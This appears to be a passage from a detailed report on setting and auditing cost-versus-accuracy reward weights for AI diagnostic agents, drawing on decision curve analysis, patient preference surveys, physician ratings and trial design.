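In the 2025 results, removing the budget costs about $117,000 per extra correct diagnosis, and moving from there to the ensemble costs about $68,000 for each further one. Going directly from the budgeted version to the ensemble averages about $85,000. A hospital willing to pay more than that would choose the ensemble, and one willing to pay less would keep the budget, so neither would choose the unbudgeted version without the ensemble. Fixed reward weights can miss part of a Pareto front for the same reason.

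The $139,000 figure is much less certain than it looks because it depends on only about seven cases. Testing all 304 patients without a budget costs about $970,000 more and yields about seven more correct diagnoses, a difference of 2.3 percentage points. Each extra correct diagnosis would have cost about $242,000 if there had been four of them, or about $97,000 if there had been ten. The judge's mistakes could easily change the difference by three cases. If it disagreed with doctors as often as it did in the 2025 study, it would do so in about 14 of the 304 cases, though many of these errors would affect both versions equally.

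The 2025 figure of $85,000 is for the ensemble and the 2026 figure of $139,000 is for a single panel without a budget, so the rise does not mean that accuracy has become more expensive. The comparable 2025 figure is $117,000, which depends on about six cases.

SDBench also gives the same credit for diagnosing scurvy, which is cheap to cure, as for naming the exact subtype of an untreatable disease, so the price of the extra tests alone doesn't show whether they were worth it.

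### An agent that costs more and is right more often

The opposite choice appears in Peng and colleagues' work on CDPR, their trained agent with penalties for the number and price of tests. In their private-hospital test, a rival agent called DiagAgent-14B was 4.2 percentage points more accurate but spent $263 per patient, compared with $17 for CDPR. Each extra correct diagnosis therefore cost

($263 − $17) / 0.042 ≈ $5,900

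Peng and colleagues prefer the cheaper agent, which saves $246,000 on tests for every 1,000 patients but makes 42 fewer correct diagnoses. This choice makes sense if those 42 patients have mild illnesses that a doctor would soon recognise anyway, or if the hospital could help more people by spending the money elsewhere. It would be hard to defend if several of them had leukaemia. The hospital can't tell from either agent's accuracy which of these situations it is in.

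The preference is at least consistent with the training objective. If CDPR's prices are in dollars, its scoring formula gives a correct diagnosis the same weight as $50 of tests, so paying $5,900 for one would sharply lower the score. A hospital willing to pay that much shouldn't use the formula unchanged, but it could keep the training method and reduce the weight on price.

The choice can also vary by patient. Suppose a hospital used the cheaper agent first and paid for the more expensive workup only for the quarter of patients with the least certain diagnoses. If those patients accounted for three-quarters of the extra correct diagnoses, each extra one would cost about $2,000 instead of $5,900. The saving depends on the agent estimating its own uncertainty accurately.

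### Why dollar figures from different studies do not match

The same calculation works for other agents described earlier, with very different results.

| Comparison | Source of prices | Extra accuracy | Extra cost per patient | Cost per extra correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO in 2026, without a budget instead of with one | A US health system's published prices | 2.3 points | $3,189 | $139,000 |
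| MAI-DxO in 2025, ensemble instead of panel with a budget | A US health system's published prices | 5.6 points | $4,787 | $85,000 |
| LA-CDM, without the price penalty instead of with it | A Boston hospital's list prices | 1.0 point | $132 | $13,200 |
| DiagAgent-14B instead of CDPR | Medicare fees for CDPR's price measure | 4.2 points | $246 | $5,900 |
| *MedAction*'s agent, trained instead of untrained | Medicare fees | 24 points | $170 | $710 |

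Extra correct diagnoses cost nearly 200 times less with *MedAction*'s training than with MAI-DxO's budget removed, but much of that difference comes from the test prices used. Suppose CT scans correct the diagnosis of one in every 20 patients scanned. Each extra correct diagnosis would then cost about $26,000 at the Boston hospital's list price of $1,306 per scan, but about $600 at CDPR's Medicare-based price of $29.73.

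For the five tests compared earlier, the Boston prices were 10 to 83 times the Medicare-based ones. If DiagAgent-14B's extra tests had similar ratios, its $5,900 would be between $59,000 and $490,000 at Boston prices. Both MAI-DxO figures fall within that range, so the two groups were quite possibly looking at diagnoses of similar cost, which one group considered too expensive.

The studies also include different costs. SDBench adds $300 for each visit, whereas CDPR's price term covers only tests, and it groups tests that a laboratory bills together.

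The cost of each further correct diagnosis also depends on the patients and the starting accuracy. *MedAction*'s untrained model was right in 46% of cases, which left many diagnoses that an ordinary test could correct. The MAI-DxO panel with a budget was already right about 80% of the time, so the remaining cases were probably the hardest. Each further correct diagnosis would probably cost more there, even if every study used the same prices.

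Studies also differ in what they count as a correct diagnosis. SDBench accepts an answer that misses a minor detail, while another program may require an exact match or check only the general type of disease. A stricter rule can change the measured gain in accuracy, and therefore the cost of each additional correct diagnosis, even when the tests are the same.

If researchers published how many tests of each type an agent orders, anyone could price two agents' workups with the same list and compare them more easily. 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that Microsoft will share SDBench's scoring code and cost estimation method with researchers, which should help. A shared estimator would still not make rare journal cases comparable with ordinary visits.

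### Patients who may need no tests

Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of SDBench's patients is healthy or has a harmless complaint. Ordering tests is therefore nearly always sensible. In an ordinary clinic, an agent also has to recognise when a patient needs no tests.

Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) describes a study published in *NEJM AI*. The researchers gave 24 AI systems the presenting information from 200 real outpatient and emergency visits and asked each for a plan. They then compared these plans with what the patients' doctors had done, using 2026 Medicare rates for tests and referrals.

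The AI plans cost an average of $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the doctors' plans. Extra tests and extra specialist referrals each accounted for about half the difference. In two-thirds of the visits the doctor ordered no tests, yet every AI system recommended testing in those visits, often a standard panel. Systems built for medicine were no more restrained than general chatbots. Telling the systems to consider cost only partly closed the gap.

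These systems wrote a complete plan at once, so they could not order one test and stop when it came back normal. An agent that orders tests one at a time might do better. The doctors' plans also don't establish the right amount of testing, because the doctors may have missed something that an extra test would have found.

By the calculation used for MAI-DxO, if a hospital is willing to pay $5,900 for one more correct diagnosis, the AI plans would need to add about 3.7 correct diagnoses per 100 visits to justify the extra $217 per visit. That seems unlikely in a group where doctors mostly saw no reason to test, but only a study that followed the patients could rule it out.

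The emergency cases in the 2026 MAI-DxO study only partly fill this gap. ICT&health describes them as emergency department admission records. Admitted patients are usually sicker than those sent home, so these cases may include few people who needed only reassurance.

### Why simulated cases do not establish patient benefit

SDBench includes no healthy patients, so it can't measure false alarms, as Nori and colleagues point out. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients at a clinic have a serious disease. An agent that correctly diagnoses 83% of them finds about 17. If it also gives 5% of the other 980 patients a serious diagnosis, 49 people receive a false alarm, and about three in four of its serious diagnoses are wrong. The agent would score 83% on SDBench at any false-alarm rate.

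Simulated patients also don't bleed after a biopsy or get worse while waiting for the result, which the gatekeeper returns as quickly as a blood pressure reading. Nori and colleagues use money as a rough stand-in for such burdens, partly to discourage agents from ordering scans and biopsies indiscriminately. They say a practical agent would have to consider invasiveness, discomfort, waiting time and test availability separately.

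The simulation ends at diagnosis, before treatment. If the agent takes three days to identify an infection that a doctor would have treated on the first day, its answer counts as correct even if the delay would have harmed the patient. A doctor who gives the right treatment without naming the exact disease gets no credit. The 80.3% and 46.8% on emergency cases therefore measure how often the recorded disease was named, which is only part of what emergency patients need.

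Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will talk to the system directly, and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent assessments. 字母榜 reports that the study will examine whether MAI-DxO can help decide which emergency patients need attention first. This will be a harder test than questioning a gatekeeper with a complete file, because real patients forget things, answer a different question from the one they were asked, and sometimes leave before their results arrive.

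The hospital is also the source of MIMIC-IV-ED, the dataset behind the emergency cases, so good results there would not show that the system works equally well in a hospital with different patients, equipment and testing habits. Comparing the system's assessments with the doctors' could show that they agree, but not that patients fare better when doctors follow the system's advice.

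## Checking the objective against clinical priorities

A reward function can be free of loopholes and still reflect priorities that no doctor or patient holds. The easiest checks for this come before training and require little more than a few willing doctors and patients. Later checks examine which tests the trained agent orders, and the slowest involve following real patients to see whether they fare better.

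### Asking doctors how many tests they would accept

A designer can ask doctors about the trade-offs that the weights imply, such as the 186 tests per extra correct diagnosis under Chen and colleagues' 2019 weights. The designer needs to ask about each test separately, because the acceptable number varies by test. *Decision curve analysis for quantifying the additional benefit of a new marker* gives the example of sparing one patient a cardiac catheterisation. Doctors would probably accept 300 cholesterol measurements for that, but not 300 MRI scans.

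The conversation can be short. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers*, imagine a urologist who would biopsy no more than ten men to find one high-grade prostate cancer, which implies a risk threshold of about 10%. Some colleagues might biopsy at 6% or 7%. The urologist reasons that nobody should biopsy below 5%, because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. Patients who dislike procedures might wait until the risk is 15%, but few would refuse above 20%. The urologist only has to find a range of reasonable thresholds, not the correct one.

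If the weights fall outside the range that doctors give, the designer can change them before training the agent. The check works best for one disease at a time, and it can't show whether the trained agent will follow the trade-off.

### Net benefit and test harm

Vickers and Elkin turned such answers into a score in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). For N patients, with a harm for testing included, the score is

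net benefit = (cases found − w × false alarms − h × tests) / N

The weight w is how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case. A doctor who would biopsy ten men to find one cancer accepts nine unnecessary biopsies per cancer, so w is 1/9. If t is the lowest probability of disease at which someone would act, then w = t / (1 − t). *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) explains that a man who would have a biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but not below, treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

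The test harm h is one divided by the largest number of tests a doctor would order to find one case if the test were perfect. A doctor who would order at most 30 MRI scans to find one cancer sets h at 1/30, or 0.033, and one who would order at most 20 sets it at 0.05.

Each term corresponds to a part of the reward function as follows, where M is the penalty for a missed case, F is the penalty for a false alarm and c is the test cost.

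| Net benefit | Reward function | When M = 10, F = 1 and c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a case found, always 1 | M | 10 |
| Weight of a false alarm, w | F / M | 0.1 |
| Harm of a test, h | c / M | 0.005 |

A test harm of 0.05 therefore differs from a test cost of 0.05. With M at 10, a test cost of 0.05 means accepting 200 tests per case found, and a designer who wants to accept only 20 has to raise c to 0.5. In the simpler reward function that gives +1 for a right diagnosis and −1 for a wrong one, finding a case instead of missing it raises the reward by 2, so accepting 20 tests per case found requires a test cost of 0.1.

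To see what difference the harm makes, suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have the disease, that the test flags 90% of sick patients and clears 90% of healthy ones, and that a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose also that an agent can ask a few free questions and use the answers to pick out 400 patients at higher risk, 40 of whom have the disease.

| Policy | Cases found | False alarms | Tests | Net benefit if tests are harmless | Net benefit if h = 0.05 |
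|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call everyone healthy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Call everyone sick | 50 | 950 | 0 | −0.045 | −0.045 |
| Test everyone | 45 | 95 | 1,000 | 0.0355 | −0.0145 |
| Test the 400 at higher risk | 36 | 36 | 400 | 0.0324 | 0.0124 |

Testing everyone is best if tests are harmless. At a harm of 0.05 per test, it is worse than doing nothing, because it takes 22 tests to find each case. The selective policy takes 11 tests per case, and its net benefit of 0.0124 is equivalent to finding 12 cases among the 1,000 patients without testing anyone or raising any false alarms.

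Most people can agree on the selective policy without agreeing on the exact harm, because it is the best of the four for anyone who would accept between 13 and 193 tests per case. Allenbrand recommends reporting such ranges and repeating the analysis from several points of view, since a patient may give more weight to anxiety than a hospital does.

dcurves' *Decision Curve Analysis*, a guide to a statistics program, shows a similar reversal with an example dataset of 750 patients. An earlier assessment has already sorted them into low, intermediate and high risk of cancer. While the extra blood marker is treated as harmless, measuring it in everyone gives the highest net benefit at most reasonable thresholds. With a harm of 0.033 per measurement and a threshold of 10%, measuring it in everyone has a net benefit of 0.057, compared with 0.066 for measuring it only in patients at intermediate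 risk. The program multiplies the harm by the share of patients who have the test, which is also how an agent that orders tests selectively should be scored.

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold t. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest labelling the axes "benefit" and "preference". In the 2016 example, 25 of 100 men have high-grade prostate cancer. A new marker would reduce unnecessary biopsies from 75 to 50 but miss three cancers. For a doctor who would do up to ten biopsies to find one cancer, the marker's net benefit is 16.4%, slightly below the 16.7% from biopsying every man. At a threshold of 20%, the marker's net benefit is 9.5%, compared with 6.25% from biopsying every man. So the marker helps only doctors and patients who are fairly reluctant to biopsy. An agent whose curve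 is highest across all reasonable thresholds is a much safer choice.

If the designer takes w and h from the reward function, net benefit ranks policies exactly as the reward does, so it can't show whether the reward reflects clinical priorities. The weights have to come from clinicians and patients. The data also have to suit the calculation. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues warn that a model can look far too good when tested on the patients it learned from. In their example, a model built from 20 columns of random numbers would appear to have some skill. False alarms can be counted only if the test patients include healthy people in realistic numbers, so a benchmark of published case challenges is unsuitable. The formula covers one yes-or-no decision, so an agent that considers 200 diseases needs a separate curve for each important one.

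### Choice experiments with patients

Doctors' answers don't show how much patients mind a test. In a choice experiment, researchers offer people pairs of imaginary tests that differ in features such as waiting time and price, and often add the option of no test. From many such choices they estimate how much each feature matters. Suppose the estimates are

value of a test = 0.04 × accuracy in percentage points − 0.02 × weeks of waiting

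One week of waiting is then as bad as losing half a percentage point of accuracy. If a right diagnosis scores +1 and a wrong one −1, half a percentage point is worth 0.01, so the agent should lose 0.01 for each week of waiting. A designer can set the penalties for other burdens in the same way.

Woode, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Preferences for Subtyping Primary Aldosteronism*, used this method with 583 Australians who had high blood pressure. The tests were meant to show whether surgery could cure people of a hormone disorder that raises blood pressure. The standard test takes blood from the veins of both adrenal glands and can last three hours. The researchers compared it with a scan and with a computer prediction based on information doctors already have. In the main scenario, the prediction was 80% accurate, immediate and free. The other two were 90% accurate, with a three-month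 wait, minor side effects and a bill of 500 Australian dollars. The researchers estimated that 68% of people would choose the prediction.

An agent with a uniform test cost of 0.05 would make the opposite choice. Ten extra points of accuracy would raise its expected reward by 0.20, so it would order the vein sampling for everyone, even though most of these people would give up some accuracy to avoid the wait, the side effects and the bill. This is direct evidence against using uniform test costs as a proxy for patient benefit, at least when the tests differ this much.

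However, patients sometimes prefer the more invasive test. *Patient preferences for investigating cancer-related symptoms in Australian general practice* (Venning, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 3,013 people aged 40 or over about symptoms that carry a cancer risk of roughly 1% to 3%. Waiting time and cost mattered most to them, followed by the type of test. They generally favoured more invasive tests, such as a colonoscopy over a stool test. They usually preferred having a test to having none, but this preference was weaker for the lowest-risk symptoms.

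The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Woode and colleagues listed accuracy as a separate feature, but Venning and colleagues did not, so people who chose a colonoscopy in Venning's survey may have wanted a reliable answer rather than an invasive procedure. If so, a designer who gave invasive tests a bonus based on that survey would mistakenly favor invasiveness, since the reward function already rewards accuracy.

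Patients who have had the tests can also help check the objective. In *Magnetic resonance enterography, small bowel ultrasound and colonoscopy*, patients being investigated for Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, rated accuracy as the most important feature of a test. Waiting time and the number of tests before a diagnosis came next, ahead of discomfort and fasting. Of the 125 who had a preference between MRI and ultrasound, 100 chose ultrasound. The patients' concern about the number of tests gives some support to penalizing how many tests an agent orders, as well as what each test involves.

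Some survey answers are too extreme to use directly in a reward function. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) asked about a CT scan that screens for bowel cancer. On average, patients and professionals accepted 2,250 extra false alarms for one more cancer found, but only six for one more polyp, a growth that may later become cancerous. The cancer figure implies treating a patient as sick once the risk reaches 0.04%. In the table above, even a negative result leaves a 0.6% chance of disease, so an agent with that ratio would call all 1,000 patients sick whatever the test showed.

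People may well care that much about finding cancer, but it is hard to picture 2,250 worried people, and survey participants don't have to find the staff to investigate them all. The gap between 2,250 and six is more useful than either number, because it shows that using the same penalty for every missed condition would badly misrepresent what people want.

### When patients and doctors disagree

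Physicians and patients often rank the features of a test differently. *Patient and physician preferences for non-invasive diagnostic cardiovascular imaging technologies* found that patients choosing a heart scan cared most about risks and side effects and tended to avoid radiation, while physicians cared most about the patient's bill. *Colorectal cancer screening preferences among physicians and individuals at average risk* found that physicians preferred colonoscopy for bowel cancer screening, while the people who would be screened preferred a blood or stool test.

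Doctors can also misjudge what patients want. *A Review of Studies Examining Stated Preferences for Cancer Screening* mentions ongoing research on bowel cancer in which doctors often expected patients to turn down screening that the patients wanted. A designer who asks doctors to speak for patients may therefore set the weights too high or too low.

The people who bear a burden should have the main say in how heavily the reward penalizes it. Patients know best how much they mind a needle, a wait or a false alarm. Doctors can better estimate how often a test misses disease and what happens when it does, and patients need that information before they decide how much each burden should count. Venning and colleagues cite research in which patients tended to underestimate the risks of tests and overestimate their benefits. When an insurer or the public pays, patients also have little reason to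 consider the price, so the people who answer for the budget should decide separately how much weight to give money.

Vickers and colleagues argue that patients need not help set the range of thresholds in a research study, because the range already allows for different preferences. This is reasonable when the study only has to recommend a model, but less convincing for a reward function, which applies one fixed set of weights to every patient.

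Averaging the answers can produce weights that suit hardly anyone. When Woode and colleagues left cost out of the choices, people fell into two groups, with about 60% keen to have the tests and 40% much less interested. In *Patient preferences for the diagnosis of coeliac disease*, adults generally preferred a blood test to an endoscopy with a biopsy, but men and people who had already had an endoscopy were more likely to choose the endoscopy. These differences are a good reason for the agent to ask patients what they prefer before it orders an unpleasant test.

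### Priorities inferred from past decisions

Doctors' decisions sometimes reveal their priorities better than their survey answers do. *Inverse Active Sensing* (Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2020) describes a method for estimating the weights on accuracy, speed and cost that would best explain someone's recorded behaviour, including which information they gathered and when they stopped. This reverses ordinary training, which starts with a reward function and looks for the behaviour that scores best.

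For the 90% test, with M at 10 and F at 1, testing is worthwhile above a disease probability of 1.6% when c is 0.05, and above 6.6% when c is 0.5. A doctor who starts ordering the test at about 6.6% is therefore acting as if c were 0.5. A designer can compare this implied value of c with what the same doctor says in an interview, and a large gap is a good reason to ask more questions.

But past decisions may not reflect good priorities. A doctor who owns a scanner may order scans even when disease is very unlikely, and the method would then estimate a low test cost. It can't distinguish deep concern about missed disease from fear of a lawsuit or the desire to earn a fee. Mistaken beliefs about risk also distort the estimate. If a doctor thinks that a patient's risk is 6.6% when it is really 1.6%, the estimated test cost will be ten times too low.

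Estimating reward weights from doctors' records is more useful for finding problems than for setting the weights. For example, a hospital could estimate the weights separately for salaried doctors and for doctors who profit from tests. If the two groups see similar patients but the implied test cost is much lower for the doctors who profit, the designer has good reason not to train an agent on their records.

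### Agreement with guidelines and reactions to price

Researchers can compare a trained agent's test orders with medical guidelines. Bani-Harouni and colleagues did this for LA-CDM, their agent for abdominal pain. It chose ultrasound, the standard test, in 64.9% of suspected cholecystitis cases. It chose CT in 85.1% of suspected appendicitis cases, which they describe as consistent with guidelines.

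This is reassuring about the agent's medical sense but is weak evidence of its priorities. Ultrasound and CT have almost the same list price, so the price penalty hardly affected the choice between them. The agent also learned from records in which doctors had presumably ordered ultrasound more often for gallbladder trouble, and it could get an ultrasound result only when a doctor had ordered one. An agent can choose the recommended scan and still order several useless blood tests as well. Departing from the guideline isn't necessarily an error either, since some of the other 35% of patients may not have needed an ultrasound.

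Changing the prices tests the objective more directly. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues made blood counts prohibitively expensive, the agent ordered them in 2.5% of cases, down from 19.2%, so it does respond to prices. The micro F1 score, which here equals the share of correct diagnoses, fell from 84.1 to 81.9. The macro F1 score, which weights each disease equally, fell further, from 81.3 to 77.8. Accuracy probably fell most for the less common diseases, and the overall share of correct diagnoses partly hides that drop.

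Accuracy on cholecystitis fell from 83.6% to 75.0% when the agent was retrained with prices that differed by no more than about 7%. The price changes don't explain such a large drop. A designer should therefore train several agents with the same prices before attributing a shift of this size to a price.

A wider set of price checks would cost little compared with a clinical trial. The designer could raise the price of one test in steps and check that orders fall gradually, first for the patients who have least to gain from it. The designer could also add a fictitious test that returns random results. An agent that keeps ordering it must be gaining something other than information about the disease, such as an intermediate reward. These checks only show whether the agent follows the weights, so the weights themselves could still be wrong.

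### Ratings by physicians

Physicians can judge decisions that no guideline covers. Peng and colleagues asked three board-certified physicians, each with at least five years' experience, to rate the team's agent, CDPR, and four others. The researchers picked 300 points partway through workups, 100 from each of three test sets. At each point, the physicians saw what was known about the patient, followed by each agent's reasoning and proposed next step. They didn't know which agent gave which answer, what happened afterwards or what the final diagnosis was.

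The physicians scored every answer from 1 to 5 on five scales. Two covered whether the reasoning used all the important information and whether the evidence supported it. The other three covered whether the proposed step was relevant to the likely diseases, how much it would reveal and whether it was worth its cost. The physicians worked independently and agreed well. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was above 0.7 on every scale.

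CDPR came first on all five scales. It averaged 4.7 for how much a step would reveal and 4.5 for cost-effectiveness, while the next-best agent averaged 4.0 on both. Both differences were statistically significant. Hiding the agents' identities and the final diagnosis from the physicians was good practice, because a physician who knows that a patient had appendicitis will tend to favor the agent that ordered a CT scan.

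We can't tell from the ratings whether CDPR's test penalties caused its lead. The physicians compared it with three general or medical language models and a system in which several models confer, but not with a version of the model that Peng and colleagues had trained on correct diagnoses alone. That comparison would have been the most useful for judging the objective.

The cost-effectiveness scale also combines money, time, invasiveness, risk and repetition in one number. An agent could score a 4 by choosing cheap but unpleasant tests, or expensive but gentle ones. Scoring the hospital's costs and the patient's burden separately would distinguish these cases.

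Good individual steps don't guarantee a good result either. A third of the rated decisions came from a private hospital's patients, and CDPR diagnosed only 30% of that hospital's cases correctly. Some of the cases were very hard, and every other trained agent in the comparison also misdiagnosed roughly two-thirds of the hospital's cases. But physicians who see one step at a time may not notice that an agent tends to stop testing too soon. Showing them complete workups, including the decision to stop, would let them check for this.

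### Results for different groups of patients

An average can hide a group that the agent serves badly, so designers should report accuracy, tests per patient and missed serious diseases by age, sex, ethnicity and insurance status. Differences by insurance status deserve particular attention because they can reveal that financial incentives affect which tests the agent orders. If two patients have the same symptoms and the same chance of disease, there is no medical reason to order more scans for the one with better insurance.

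Small test sets make this check weak. Suppose that 48 of 240 test patients are poorly insured and the agent diagnoses 80% of patients correctly in both groups. Chance alone could produce a gap of 12 percentage points in measured accuracy. Finding no significant difference with so few patients is therefore only weak evidence that the agent is equally accurate for both groups. The number of tests is usually easier to compare than accuracy, because every patient contributes to it whether or not the diagnosis is in doubt.

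A test may work less well in some groups, so giving each group the same number of tests doesn't guarantee equal care. For this reason, Allenbrand's method allows sensitivity and specificity to differ between patients. If a test flags 90% of sick men but only 70% of sick women, the agent should give a negative result less weight when the patient is a woman, and she may need a second test.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is a well-known warning about using cost as a measure of medical need. It examined software that picked out patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so Black patients had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share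 of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This bias could arise without anyone intending it, because the designers predicted cost accurately but spending was a poor proxy for need. A diagnosis agent could repeat the mistake if its designer used past spending to decide how serious each disease is, or assumed that a group needs as many tests as it used to receive. Subtracting a test's price from the reward doesn't by itself create this bias, but it could still do harm if the agent learned that tests rarely change the recorded diagnosis of people whose diseases doctors tend to miss.

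### Trials that follow patients

All the checks so far rely on opinions or records, but only a study of real care can show whether patients are better off. Vickers and colleagues recommend such "impact studies" because doctors and patients don't always act on a prediction as the calculation assumes. For example, an anxious doctor may order a biopsy even when the risk is low, so an agent's decision not to order one wouldn't spare the patient the procedure.

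A trial of a diagnosis agent should count deaths, complications, time to the right treatment, return visits and patients' own reports of their health. It should also record the tests and procedures that follow the diagnosis, because the reward function largely omits them. Microsoft's planned hospital study of MAI-DxO compares the system's assessments with doctors', which is a sensible step before such a trial but can't replace it.

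Patient outcomes are much harder to study than accuracy because serious harm is fairly rare. Suppose an agent raises the share of correct diagnoses from 80% to 85%. A trial with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting that improvement needs about 900 patients in each group. If the agent also reduces serious complications from 2% to 1.5% of patients, a trial to detect that reduction needs about 10,800 in each group. A trial of that size is expensive, so it is reasonable to do cheaper checks first, but the expense does not justify reporting accuracy as though it were patient benefit.

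A trial that compares an agent with ordinary care tests the whole product, including its language model and screen design. To test the objective itself, researchers could have some clinics use an agent trained with one set of reward weights and others use the same agent trained with another. They would assign whole clinics rather than individual patients because a doctor might learn from one version of the agent and apply the lesson to a patient assigned to the other. If an agent that accepts 40 tests per correct diagnosis leaves patients no better off than one that accepts 20, the extra tests are hard to defend.

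### Who may change the weights

A hospital could pass all these checks and change the weights the following month. Somebody has to be able to change them, because tests get cheaper, new ones appear and people find mistakes. The decision should rest with a group of clinicians and patients whose pay doesn't depend on how many tests the agent orders. Finance staff can supply prices, and engineers can adjust settings that affect only how well the agent learns, but neither should be able to change the weight given to a missed disease.

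Managers are responsible for the budget, and a limit on spending can be legitimate. But they can state the limit openly as a budget, along with the number of extra correct diagnoses that would be made without it, instead of hiding it in a test cost. Patients and doctors can then argue about the limit itself.

An outsider needs a dated record of every change, with the old and new weights, who proposed and approved it, and the reason they gave. The record should also give the expected effect on diagnoses, orders and the hospital's income. For the earlier invented test, which adds one percentage point of accuracy and earns a hospital $20 each time, an entry for lowering the test cost from 0.05 to 0.01 might look like this:

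| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tests accepted per extra correct diagnosis | 40 | 200 |
| Range that clinicians and patients approved | 20 to 60 | 20 to 60 |
| Orders for this test, per 100,000 patients | 0 | 100,000 |
| Extra correct diagnoses from this test | 0 | 1,000 |
| Hospital's profit from this test | $0 | $2 million |

The hospital's profit alone does not prove a financial motive, because 1,000 more patients also get a correct diagnosis. The warning sign is that the new trade-off lies outside the approved range and the hospital gains from it. If an insurer instead raised the test cost to 0.25 to save money, the agent would accept only eight tests per correct diagnosis, and the record would show lower spending and more missed diagnoses.

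A motive can also be hidden outside the weights, so the record should cover the price list, the tests and laboratories the agent can choose from, any intermediate rewards, the source of the training records and any instructions given to a language model. An auditor with access to the scoring program can also submit the same workup several times, changing only the patient's insurer or the laboratory's name. If the score changes, the hospital should have to explain why.

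Publishing all this could help a test manufacturer get its product ordered more often, and a company may regard its weights as a trade secret. An independent auditor could instead examine the full record in confidence. The number of tests accepted per extra diagnosis should still be public, because patients need to know about the trade-off to object to it.
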